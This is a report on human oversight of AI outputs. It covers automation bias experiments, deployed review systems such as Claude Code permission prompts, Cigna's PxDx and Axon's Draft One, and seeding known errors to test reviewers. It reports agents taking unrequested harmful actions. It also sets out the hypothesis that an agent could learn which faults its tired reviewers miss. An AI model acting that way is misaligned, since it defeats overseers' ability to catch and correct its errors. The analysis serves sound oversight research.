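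The table shows how often the radiologists gave a different diagnosis when the AI was wrong and the same diagnosis when it was right. For the list, only the first diagnosis counts. The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

| Output | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Correct diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 69–75% | 81–90% |
| List of five diagnoses | 20–37% | 75–88% |
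| Step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 91–94% |

The list did worst on both measures. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors see five named options as a complete set and stop considering others. An HR reviewer might similarly accept a list of an applicant's "five main weaknesses" without asking whether the system had missed any strengths.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning had the best overall accuracy, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues think this is because the reasoning helped doctors tell good advice from bad. The table supports this explanation only when reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw reasoning accepted correct diagnoses more often than those who saw hardly any explanation, but they rejected wrong ones about as often, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch more errors.

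The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%). Among cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. However, that comparison used fewer cases, and another analysis that adjusted for the AI's accuracy still favoured the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning probably helps people use good advice, but the evidence that it helps them spot bad advice is weak.

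Citations that seem to support the AI's answer similarly make doctors more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. In the dermatology experiment, Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether each cited source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was right and the doctor had been wrong, the doctor adopted the correct answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor resisted the AI's answer 35% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 92% of the time if none did. The 35% figure comes from only 23 decisions, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

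These doctors had to judge every source before they could finalise an answer, which is more checking than most review screens require. When most of the doctors who rated a question saw support for the AI's answer, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they did not. Apparent support was therefore generally a good sign, but reviewers are most needed for errors that come with a plausible source.

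The doctors themselves decided which answers counted as supported, so the citations may not have caused all of this difference. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Linking each claim to the CV would not be enough for the recruitment system, because an assessment can quote a two-year career break accurately, link it to the right line, and still be wrong to treat it as a weakness.

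### Confidence ratings

A rating of how likely the AI is to be right could help reviewers decide what to check more closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green signal. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

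The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, their scores on those cases were about 15 points higher. But the outcome is a single score across all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the doctors rejected more wrong advice or kept more correct advice. The range of plausible effects is also wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the traffic light would work without the benchmark figure.

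This is still one of the more promising designs, because the rating came from models other than the one that gave the advice. It depends on those models noticing the fault. They may well spot an error that a researcher has inserted but miss one that language models tend to share. If all of them overlook foreign certificates, a faulty assessment will get a good rating, which will give the reviewer more reason to trust it.

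### Highlighted passages

Unlike a rating of a whole answer, highlighting can point to a particular sentence. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of a screen on 12 people. Participants read answers that GPT-5 had generated about a fictional company and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. They had five minutes and could open the source documents. In 63 of the 100 answers, the researchers had inserted a statement that contradicted the sources, one that the sources didn't support, or both.

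Without highlighting, participants got 78.1% of the questions right. They got 84.4% right when the screen highlighted doubtful sentences in one colour, 87.5% when it used separate colours for contradictions and unsupported statements, and 86.9% when it also gave a written explanation for each highlight. Between consecutive conditions, only the improvement from no highlighting to one colour was statistically significant.

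Participants who finished within the limit took about 11% longer with two colours than with one. If the HR reviewers' five minutes also rose by 11%, their daily work would take 18.5 hours, half an hour more than the team has. The second colour could therefore cause a growing backlog even if it modestly improved accuracy.

Participants ranked the version with explanations as the most useful, although it did not make them more accurate, so reviewers' preferences are evidently a poor basis for choosing a screen. With explanations, participants opened the sources about nine times per 20 answers, compared with 12 for two colours alone, and some said that the explanations saved them the effort. The evidence for this drop is weak, but the drop is consistent with the other studies, in which people treated an explanation as a substitute for checking.

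The highlighting software was unusually accurate, marking all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, perhaps because the same model had generated the material. In an extra test, Kamei and colleagues gave half of the answers deliberately wrong highlights. Participants got 78.6% of the questions right for those answers and 90% for the others. The two sets of answers were not matched for difficulty, and everyone took this test last, so part of the gap may have other causes. If the wrong highlights did cause the gap, inaccurate highlighting could cancel out the whole benefit of the technique.

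*SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty within a text, warns that readers may assume the software has checked everything it left unmarked. Methods that look for inconsistency between drafts are weakest when a model confidently repeats the same false claim each time, so they would tend to leave a systematic fault like the missed certificates unmarked.

Highlighting can also make people more likely to accept an answer if it marks supporting facts instead of doubtful passages. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether answers from a language model were right, with the facts behind each answer highlighted. They were faster with the highlights. They recognised 84% of the correct answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, and the highlights tended to make them believe an answer was accurate. In signal detection terms, they had a hit rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 16%, which implies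 a sensitivity of about 1.1. The invented HR reviewers, whose sensitivity is 1.5, may therefore be somewhat too good at catching errors.

### Why the results differ

Expertise offers only limited protection against missing errors. Practising doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty messages, while students with no special expertise recognised more than half of the wrong answers in a different task. How easily the reviewer can work out the right answer independently seems to matter more. A pathologist can look at the slide, but a doctor reading a drafted message has to suspect an error before looking anything up, and an omission gives little cause for suspicion. The recruitment system is closer to the drafted messages, at least if the reviewer has to search a long CV for whatever the assessment left out.

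The effect of the error rate is less clear. Half of the recommendations were faulty in the two trials with AI-trained doctors, compared with 22% of the drafted messages and 2.3% of the pathology predictions. The pathologists did not do worst, which suggests that rare errors are not always the hardest to catch, but they had a different task and a different measure of success. None of these experiments varied only the error rate, so they neither confirm nor refute the prediction from visual search.

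Time pressure probably makes people worse at catching AI errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to at once. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still did much worse with faulty advice. Someone with five minutes for an assessment and many more waiting would presumably be more tempted to skip the CV.

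The stakes were low in nearly all the experiments, because errors in diagnosis or hiring did not affect real patients or applicants. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but might also make them more reluctant to override the system. A recruiter who overrides a recommendation and hires someone unsuitable has to answer for it, but if the recruiter follows a recommendation to reject a good applicant, nobody is likely to find out.

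The studies also differ on whether people more often trust the AI too much or too little. In the experiments with planted errors, people mostly trusted it too much. In the JRC experiment, they would have earned more money by trusting it more. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, the language model alone did better than every group of radiologists. Both mistakes can happen in the same queue, but few of the interface studies measured both.

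### Which reviewer actions the experiments tested

Most participants in these experiments made a diagnosis or chose a candidate themselves. This is closest to overriding the AI, and it leaves out most of the actions reviewers take on a real review screen.

Of the five basic actions, modifying has been tested most directly, with discouraging results. Like the doctors who edited faulty messages without fixing them, the physicians who tested Google's "clinician cockpit" rarely improved the AI's diagnoses by editing them and sometimes made them worse. The experiment on AI agents partly tested blocking, and people approved many of the unwanted actions they could have rejected.

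None of these experiments let people regenerate a text, flag it for someone else or escalate it to an expert, so it is unknown whether reviewers escalate the right cases or check a second draft as carefully as the first. Flagging and escalating could well help, because they give a reviewer who is uneasy about a text an option besides approving or rejecting it. Reviewers could also use them to avoid difficult cases.

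### What laboratory tasks leave out

An experiment usually lasts an hour or two, and participants know that researchers are studying them. Some may guess that the researchers have planted errors. An HR reviewer who has been checking AI assessments for months has no such reason to be alert, and may have approved thousands of sound ones since the last serious fault.

Long experience with a system could also help reviewers catch its errors. A reviewer may learn that the system misses certificates listed under "Training" and go straight to that part of the CV. Participants in these experiments had little chance to learn such patterns, especially when each planted error was different.

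Participants in laboratory experiments have no colleagues to ask, no hiring manager waiting for an answer and no backlog to clear. These things affect how long a person spends on each case, so a design that works with 20 cases in a laboratory may fail with 200 a day at work. Several of the trials also used GPT-4 or ChatGPT-4o, which are well behind current models. Newer systems probably make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice.

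Some evidence suggests that practice alone is not enough to teach people to catch AI errors. Researchers report in an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine that participants in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. HR reviewers may find it even harder to learn from experience, because employers almost never find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

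## What happens in deployed systems

Outside the laboratory, usually nobody knows which of the outputs reviewers saw were faulty. Most field data therefore show how often reviewers intervened, but little about whether they were right to.

### Doctors and drafted replies

Some of the best figures come from hospitals. Epic, which makes patient record software, offers a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. The clinician sees the message and the draft together, and starts from either the draft or a blank reply.

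Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%), but in most of those they discarded nearly all of it. Only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, had a word match of 10% or more with the draft. Some clinicians may have clicked on the draft by mistake. Counting every click as acceptance would have given more than twice the actual number of accepted drafts.

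Word matches are also a crude measure. In one published exchange about a stool sample, the draft advised the patient to wait three weeks, which is how long norovirus can remain in the stool. The doctor rewrote the reply and advised four weeks. If the doctor had changed only that number, the two texts would have scored as almost identical.

The drafts saved the Dutch clinicians no time overall. Those who kept a fair part of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per reply, compared with 157 seconds for replies written from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They spent 19 seconds longer before they started writing and 14 seconds less on the writing. A typical draft had 53 words, which take about 13 seconds to read, so the extra 19 seconds were enough to read the draft but hardly enough to check it against the patient's record as well.

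The software did not let anyone send a draft without opening it for review first. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take their results to imply safe use, but they measured edits and time, not errors. (Article 14 probably doesn't cover this tool anyway. The hospital does not regard it as a medical device, and answering patients' messages isn't an obvious Annex III use.)

American clinicians used the drafts less. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analysed the logs of 75 professionals at a New York health system, who started from the draft 19.4% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports a similar rate, 20%, in an earlier Stanford pilot, which found no time savings, although the clinicians felt less burdened. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted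 Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians in a later Stanford sample used 132 of 1,570 drafts, or 8%.

Override rates would be a poor measure of these clinicians' vigilance. The rates would be 80% or more if every unused draft counted as an override, but the New York software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never got a response, so clinicians probably ignored many drafts without reading them. The New York researchers, quoted by TechTarget, estimate that reviewing a draft adds about 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone. Clinicians who used a draft answered slightly faster, in a median of 331 seconds instead of 355, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, but time spent on drafts often cancelled out the gain.

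Some evidence suggests that clinicians chose well. In the later Stanford sample, the drafts they used had an average of 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the drafts they discarded. But a language model counted the errors, and even its better version fully matched a physician's labels on only 50 of 100 messages. Clinicians may also have used drafts mainly for simple questions, which are harder to get wrong. Still, this is one of the few field studies that compare what people did with an independent estimate of quality.

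*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors at UC San Diego with and without AI drafts, across 10,679 replies. With drafts, reading time rose by 21.8% and replies became 17.9% longer, while writing time hardly changed. In the group that got the drafts first, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. One sample draft had 103 words, which take about 25 seconds to read, so doctors presumably skimmed such drafts or read them later, while editing.

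The San Diego replies ended with a line, added by the software by default, telling the patient that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. One of the published drafts already contains this line, before any doctor had reviewed or edited it. The line is a clear example of a record that shows only that a person was present. The doctors in the published samples did make real changes, and one replaced a suggestion about an X-ray with advice to come in for an examination first, but the line would have been the same if they had changed nothing.

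Doctors seem to make few changes to AI-written visit notes. In the pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, they left 143 of 960 notes (15%) unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Part of that spread comes from their specialties, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed about four times as much as family doctors. Some of it may be personal taste. A clinic-wide edit rate would therefore depend as much on which doctors were on duty as on the quality of the notes.

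### Programmers and permission prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work.

A plan is about what the user wants, and users can usually form an opinion on it easily. A request to run one more command comes in the middle of the job and mostly concerns something routine. The gap probably arises both because people think harder about plans and because plans need changing more often.

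The 97% also excludes prompts that users have turned off in advance. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the rule was often so broad that it allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

Anthropic then tested how well human approval catches dangerous commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated classifier, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

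The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. If both had checked every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Adding human review to the classifier would have caused hundreds of interruptions and stopped almost no additional commands.

The refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, though people who get through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

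Anthropic has an interest in these results because agents that stop less often are more useful and attractive to buyers. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. Anthropic's data from real sessions show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model did the grading.

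In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A provider of a high-risk system could not fully adopt this approach, because Article 14 requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system. But the provider could use a classifier to block obviously dangerous actions, so that reviewers have fewer, more interesting actions to assess.

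### Why a low override rate proves little

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a flawless reviewer who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of all commands, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. Planted commands were needed to show that the testers were missing most of the dangerous ones.

The override rate also depends on how much effort it takes to reject the AI's output, which varies widely between products. A doctor who dislikes a draft can open a blank reply and write what they would have written anyway, while a programmer who refuses a command delays their own work. This helps explain why the doctors ignore most of what the AI offers and the programmers accept nearly all of it.

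Two older public-sector systems, neither of them generative, had very low override rates. One was software that Polish job centres used from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon found they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Researchers blamed a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished the scheme in 2019.

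Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. According to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, police officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases. They could raise the score but not lower it, so they raised it in the rest. Spain replaced the system with a new version in 2025. A similar system would now count as high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III covers tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

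These rates can't tell us whether the clerks and officers were inattentive. They do set a ceiling, because reviewers can't have corrected more faults than they made changes:

hit rate ≤ override rate ÷ share of outputs that are faulty

The clerks changed 0.58% of the Polish profiles. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, the clerks corrected at most about 12% of the wrong ones (0.58 ÷ 5). If only 0.5% were wrong, they could have corrected all of them. An employer with a low override rate could use the same calculation as a first check, since it needs only an expert's estimate of the error rate in a random sample. A ceiling of 12% would be a bad sign whatever else the log contained. A high ceiling would be only weak evidence of effective oversight, because some of the changes may have been to sound outputs.

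### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

A falling override rate may mean either that the system has improved or that the reviewers have given up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the second is a persistent danger with AI agents, where "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that somebody has to watch an agent at work because nobody can test it on everything it might do. That person has to follow its plan, tools and results, often faster than a person can read, while trying to do their own job. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do or assuming that code is right if it passes its tests. They also practise the underlying task less, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to notice mistakes. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation",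 in which operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as the system becomes able to do more by itself.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a further problem, specific to systems trained on human feedback. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easiest to approve. Later versions may then produce more confident summaries and simpler plans, which are even easier to approve. An agent could also learn which faults its reviewers often miss.

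This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. The research on vigilance and automation bias goes back decades. The evidence that using AI agents erodes people's skills is newer and thinner. It includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and a study of brain activity during essay writing. Anthropic's figures support a decline within a single session, which is different from losing a skill over years. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. This rise is inconclusive, because experienced users may have become complacent or may have learned what the agent does well.

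The feedback loop is plausible but so far mostly hypothetical. Even so, Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations seem worth following for any employer that will rely on the same reviewers for years. They recommend that reviewers do some of the work without AI, rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks, and not benefit when the output is approved. An HR officer who wrote one assessment in twenty from scratch would at least keep in practice at reading CVs, and the employer could compare those assessments with the system's.

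The paper rejects the idea that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because reading them also takes attention. That is perhaps too pessimistic about tools that reduce how much a person has to look at, several of which are on the paper's own list.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

Officials at the UK Home Office use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year on freedom of information requests about the tool. The training materials it obtained mention recommendations about EU citizens' settlement cases, bail conditions and "returns", meaning deportations.

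Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes an interface that requires officials to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one.

The first detail makes agreeing less work than disagreeing, which matters a good deal to an official with a backlog and a target. The second is odder, because the Home Office seems to have made it harder to "reverse", in the language of Article 14, the outputs that take effect. Officials most need to be able to take back a wrongly accepted recommendation, since it may lead to enforcement action against someone.

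Privacy International's evidence is about the system's design. It includes no figures on how often officials reject recommendations or how long they take, so it can't show that officials rubber-stamp them. The design does give officials a reason not to disagree, because they have to write a sentence when they do, though they might not mind writing it.

The Home Office told the Guardian in November 2024 that IPIC is a rules-based system, not AI, and that a person remains responsible for each decision. It has refused to reveal exactly which decisions the tool makes recommendations about, saying migrants could use the information to game the system. In a decision on one request for this information, the UK's information regulator, the ICO, accepted that the Home Office could lawfully withhold the remaining passages.

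On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which deals with the electronic tagging of migrants. Computer Weekly reported that the submission ran to 94 pages and that the regulator could ban the Home Office from using the tools unlawfully. No ruling seems to be public. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed IPIC among the tools the Home Office was trialling or using.

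The AI Act doesn't apply to the Home Office, and IPIC doesn't generate text. The case is still useful because the imbalance doesn't depend on how a system produces its recommendation. A recruitment system could easily have the same imbalance.

### Uber, Ola and symbolic review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human review in three judgments of 4 April 2023. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had asked for information about automated decisions that affected them. The companies' duties depended partly on whether those decisions were "based solely on automated processing" under Article 22 of the GDPR.

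Uber closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said its software only picked up signs of possible fraud, which a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021 a lower court accepted this process as human involvement.

The appeal judges disagreed, holding that Uber had failed to show that its employees' role was more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The drivers got standard messages that told them very little about what they had supposedly done.

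Uber's rule that two people had to agree looks much like the double check that Article 14 requires for biometric matches. The court still wasn't persuaded, because Uber couldn't show what either person had done. Better records or a phone call to the driver might have changed that, and the call would also have given the reviewers information beyond the software's flag.

The court found that Uber had not proved that the employees looked before clicking, not that they had failed to look. A company in the same position will generally be the only party that could have kept the evidence, so it makes sense for the company to lose if it didn't.

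In the Ola judgment, the court ordered the company to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud probability scores in automated decisions about allocating work. The case is less informative about review screens, since it mainly concerned what drivers were entitled to know about the scores.

Uber said it was disappointed that the appeal court had not recognised its "meaningful human review", and maintained that people had made the decisions. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two of the drivers the information the appeal court had required.

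EU law has since become stricter on this point. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. It also requires the people who oversee the automated systems to have the competence, training and authority to override them, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. Uber's fraud checks would probably also count as high-risk under the AI Act, since Annex III includes AI for decisions to end working relationships. The checks weren't generative, but adding a language model that wrote a persuasive paragraph about each suspicious driver would be unlikely to have made the Kraków team's role easier to prove.

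### Cigna's PxDx reviews

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment justified. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors, who can refuse payment.

Cigna's doctors could sign off refusals in batches without opening any patient's file, according to ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, 2023). Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50.

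Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At the HR reviewers' pace of five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours. No plausible change to the screen would close that gap. For its doctors to read the files, Cigna would have had to employ many more doctors or send them far fewer claims.

The average of 1.2 seconds per claim is strong evidence that doctors did not read most of the files, because nobody can read a medical file in that time. Some doctors may have opened some files, but if they spent more time on those claims, the rest must have received even less than 1.2 seconds on average.

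Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and helped pay doctors faster for routine claims. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so patients were not denied care. Patients could still be billed, however.

A class action in California followed in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. California also passed a law, in force since January 2025, under which a licensed health professional, and not an algorithm alone, must decide whether to refuse a claim as medically unnecessary. Such a rule may not change much on its own, because Cigna already had licensed doctors signing the refusals.

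PxDx falls outside EU law and is not generative AI. Article 14 might not cover even a European version, because for private health insurance Annex III lists only risk assessment and pricing, not claims handling. The case still shows how human review can become a formality when software lets a reviewer decide dozens of cases with one click. Grouping similar items can help people compare them, as participants in the oversight workshops wanted, but it becomes dangerous when a reviewer can approve the group without opening anything in it.

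### Axon's Draft One

Draft One is the closest of these cases to the recruitment system, because a language model writes the text and a person has to approve it. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, launched Draft One in 2024. It turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report with bracketed gaps for missing details. The officer fills these in, edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and copies it into the department's records system.

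Matthew Guariglia and Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that Draft One did not keep the original draft once the officer had finished with it. This was deliberate; an Axon product manager had said publicly that the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

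If a report says that a suspect reached for a weapon but the video doesn't show it, nobody can tell without the first draft whether the model invented the detail and the officer missed it, or the officer added it. An officer under cross-examination could blame the software, and nobody could check. The department also can't calculate how much officers usually change the drafts, even as an unreliable edit rate.

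Axon says the officer remains responsible for the report and must review and sign it. It also offers optional safeguards, such as requiring a minimum amount of editing before an officer can finish. That could help with officers who change nothing, but they could easily meet the minimum by rephrasing a sentence or two, just as doctors often edited the drafts of patient messages without fixing the error.

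California's legislature responded with Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. If an officer uses AI to write a report, the department must:

- state on the report that AI wrote all or part of it
- keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report
- keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio it drew on
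- have the officer sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true

The second and third requirements go beyond what the AI Act clearly demands for generated text. A defence lawyer who has the first draft, the final report and the recording can trace a false statement to its origin. A department can also use them to look for patterns, such as a model that regularly turns a mumbled answer into a confession.

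The signature adds less because officers were already signing. Comparing the two versions also doesn't show whether the officer checked the sentences they left unchanged, which are the most likely to contain the model's errors. Finding that out would require comparing a sample of reports with the recordings.

It isn't clear that Article 14 would apply to a product like this in Europe. Annex III covers AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, and a tool that writes up a recording doesn't obviously do that. A provider of a system that is plainly high-risk could still adopt the Californian rule, which would need little storage because it involves only text.

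### What the four cases have in common

In each case, the organisation could identify a person who made or confirmed the decision, and the dispute was about what that person actually did.

| | Under EU law | Generative | What the reviewer did | Main evidence about the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPIC | No | No | Accepted, or rejected with an explanation | Training materials |
| Uber | Yes | No | Confirmed a suspicion of fraud | Uber's failure to prove its account in court |
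| PxDx | No | No | Signed refusals in batches | Time per case |
| Draft One | No | Yes | Edited and signed a draft | Product design and public statements |

IPIC and PxDx both made it easier to agree with the software than to disagree with it, though to different degrees. A Home Office official who disagrees only has to write an explanation, but a Cigna doctor who read the files properly would have fallen thousands of claims behind. The Home Office could fix the imbalance with a small change to a form, whereas Cigna would have needed more doctors or fewer claims.

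The problem at Uber and Axon was instead a lack of records. Uber may well have had careful investigators in Kraków, and many police officers no doubt correct their drafts conscientiously, but neither company's system left much that would let an outsider distinguish them from people who didn't bother. That hurts careful reviewers as well as the people they make decisions about.

Outsiders also uncovered most of these problems. It took a year of information requests, a lawsuit by drivers, leaked documents and an investigation by a campaign group to establish fairly basic facts about how people reviewed these outputs. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, which should reveal some problems sooner, although an employer that looks only at override rates could miss all four problems described here.

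The cases differ most in how much they prove. The PxDx times come close to showing that no real review took place. The IPIC materials show only that officials had an incentive to agree, and the Uber judgment depended on what the company could not demonstrate. The evidence that would settle the matter for Draft One no longer exists for reports written before departments began keeping first drafts. Nobody has published how many faulty outputs the reviewers saw in any of the four cases, so nobody can calculate what share they caught.

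## How to test whether oversight works

Measuring what share of faulty outputs reviewers catch requires knowing which outputs are faulty. An authority examining the recruitment system could arrange a test with known faults or ask the provider for the results of one. It would be much easier to check only that the stop button, the manual and the training certificates exist, but that would not measure how often reviewers catch faults.

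### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer and colleagues expect compliance tests for Article 14 to fall between a checklist and an empirical test. A checklist turns the article into items an auditor can tick, such as whether reviewers have a stop button and know about automation bias. In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a set period, and researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override those outputs correctly.

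Checklists are good at finding gross failures. For example, an auditor doesn't need an experiment to know that reviewers who can't open the CV will miss omitted qualifications. But a company can satisfy every item on a checklist and still have reviewers who miss most faults. Auditors could also keep adding items indefinitely, such as reviewers' skills or the length of their shifts.

An empirical test measures what matters under the law, but it takes people who know how to run and interpret user studies. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and a new model or new reviewers could make them out of date. Because they worry about the cost, Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. But a company with immaculate paperwork and inattentive reviewers would pass the checklist and never be tested. For high-risk systems, it would be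 safer to use a short checklist to catch obvious failures and then run at least a small empirical test on any system that passes.

Neither approach has an agreed pass mark. The Act sets no hit rate for "effective" oversight, and the draft European standard's subclause on testing for automation bias is probably too short to set one. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

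A provider can at least set its pass mark before the test. In its guidance *Human review*, the UK's information regulator, the ICO, asks for a similar plan, with a sample size, target rates and acceptable tolerances, when people check an AI system's accuracy. The same format would suit a test of the reviewers.

### Seeding the review queue

A seeded error is a known fault that someone places in the queue on purpose. The best seeded errors are faults that experts have already found in real assessments, used in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

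The test set should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review tools. The best tool caught 71 errors, and the tools together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People may catch more omissions than the tools did, but a test with only wrong dates and inflated claims could still make an interface look better than it is.

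Some faults are also easier to score than others. Lijo seeded drafts with wrong figures, such as transposed digits or another company's number, so a program could check whether the final version was right. A program could also check for a missing certificate, but not for an unfair judgement about a career break. Before the test, two experts should independently agree that each such judgement is faulty and on how to correct it.

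The safest way to insert a fault is to invent an applicant, with a CV and a faulty assessment that look like all the others. Altering a real applicant's assessment is less work, but the reviewer then has to judge the same person again from the unaltered assessment and may remember the invented weakness.

Some seeds should enter the system before the automatic checks. *Beyond Accuracy* points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. In the running example, the routing rule sends 70% of faulty assessments to reviewers, who catch 60% of those, so they would catch only 42% of the seeds that enter at the start. Placing seeds directly in the review queue would give a hit rate of 60% and miss the effect of faults that bypass the queue.

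An invented applicant can still harm real ones, such as by taking an interview slot. Each seed needs a mark that the reviewer can't see, and the delivery tool must block anything with that mark. The software should also exclude seeds from the interview rates that the HR manager monitors. If a reviewer escalates a seed, the test should end there so that the head of payroll doesn't investigate a fake certificate.

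What matters for scoring is whether the fault would have left the queue:

| What the reviewer does with the seeded fault | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocks, flags or escalates the assessment and identifies the fault | Hit |
| Corrects the fault and, if necessary, the recommendation | Hit |
| Edits the text but leaves the fault in | Miss |
| Regenerates the assessment | Depends on the version they finally approve |
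| Rejects the assessment for an unrelated reason | Counted separately |

The third row matters because doctors in the experiment on patient messages often edited faulty drafts without fixing them. The queue also needs some assessments that experts have confirmed are sound, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

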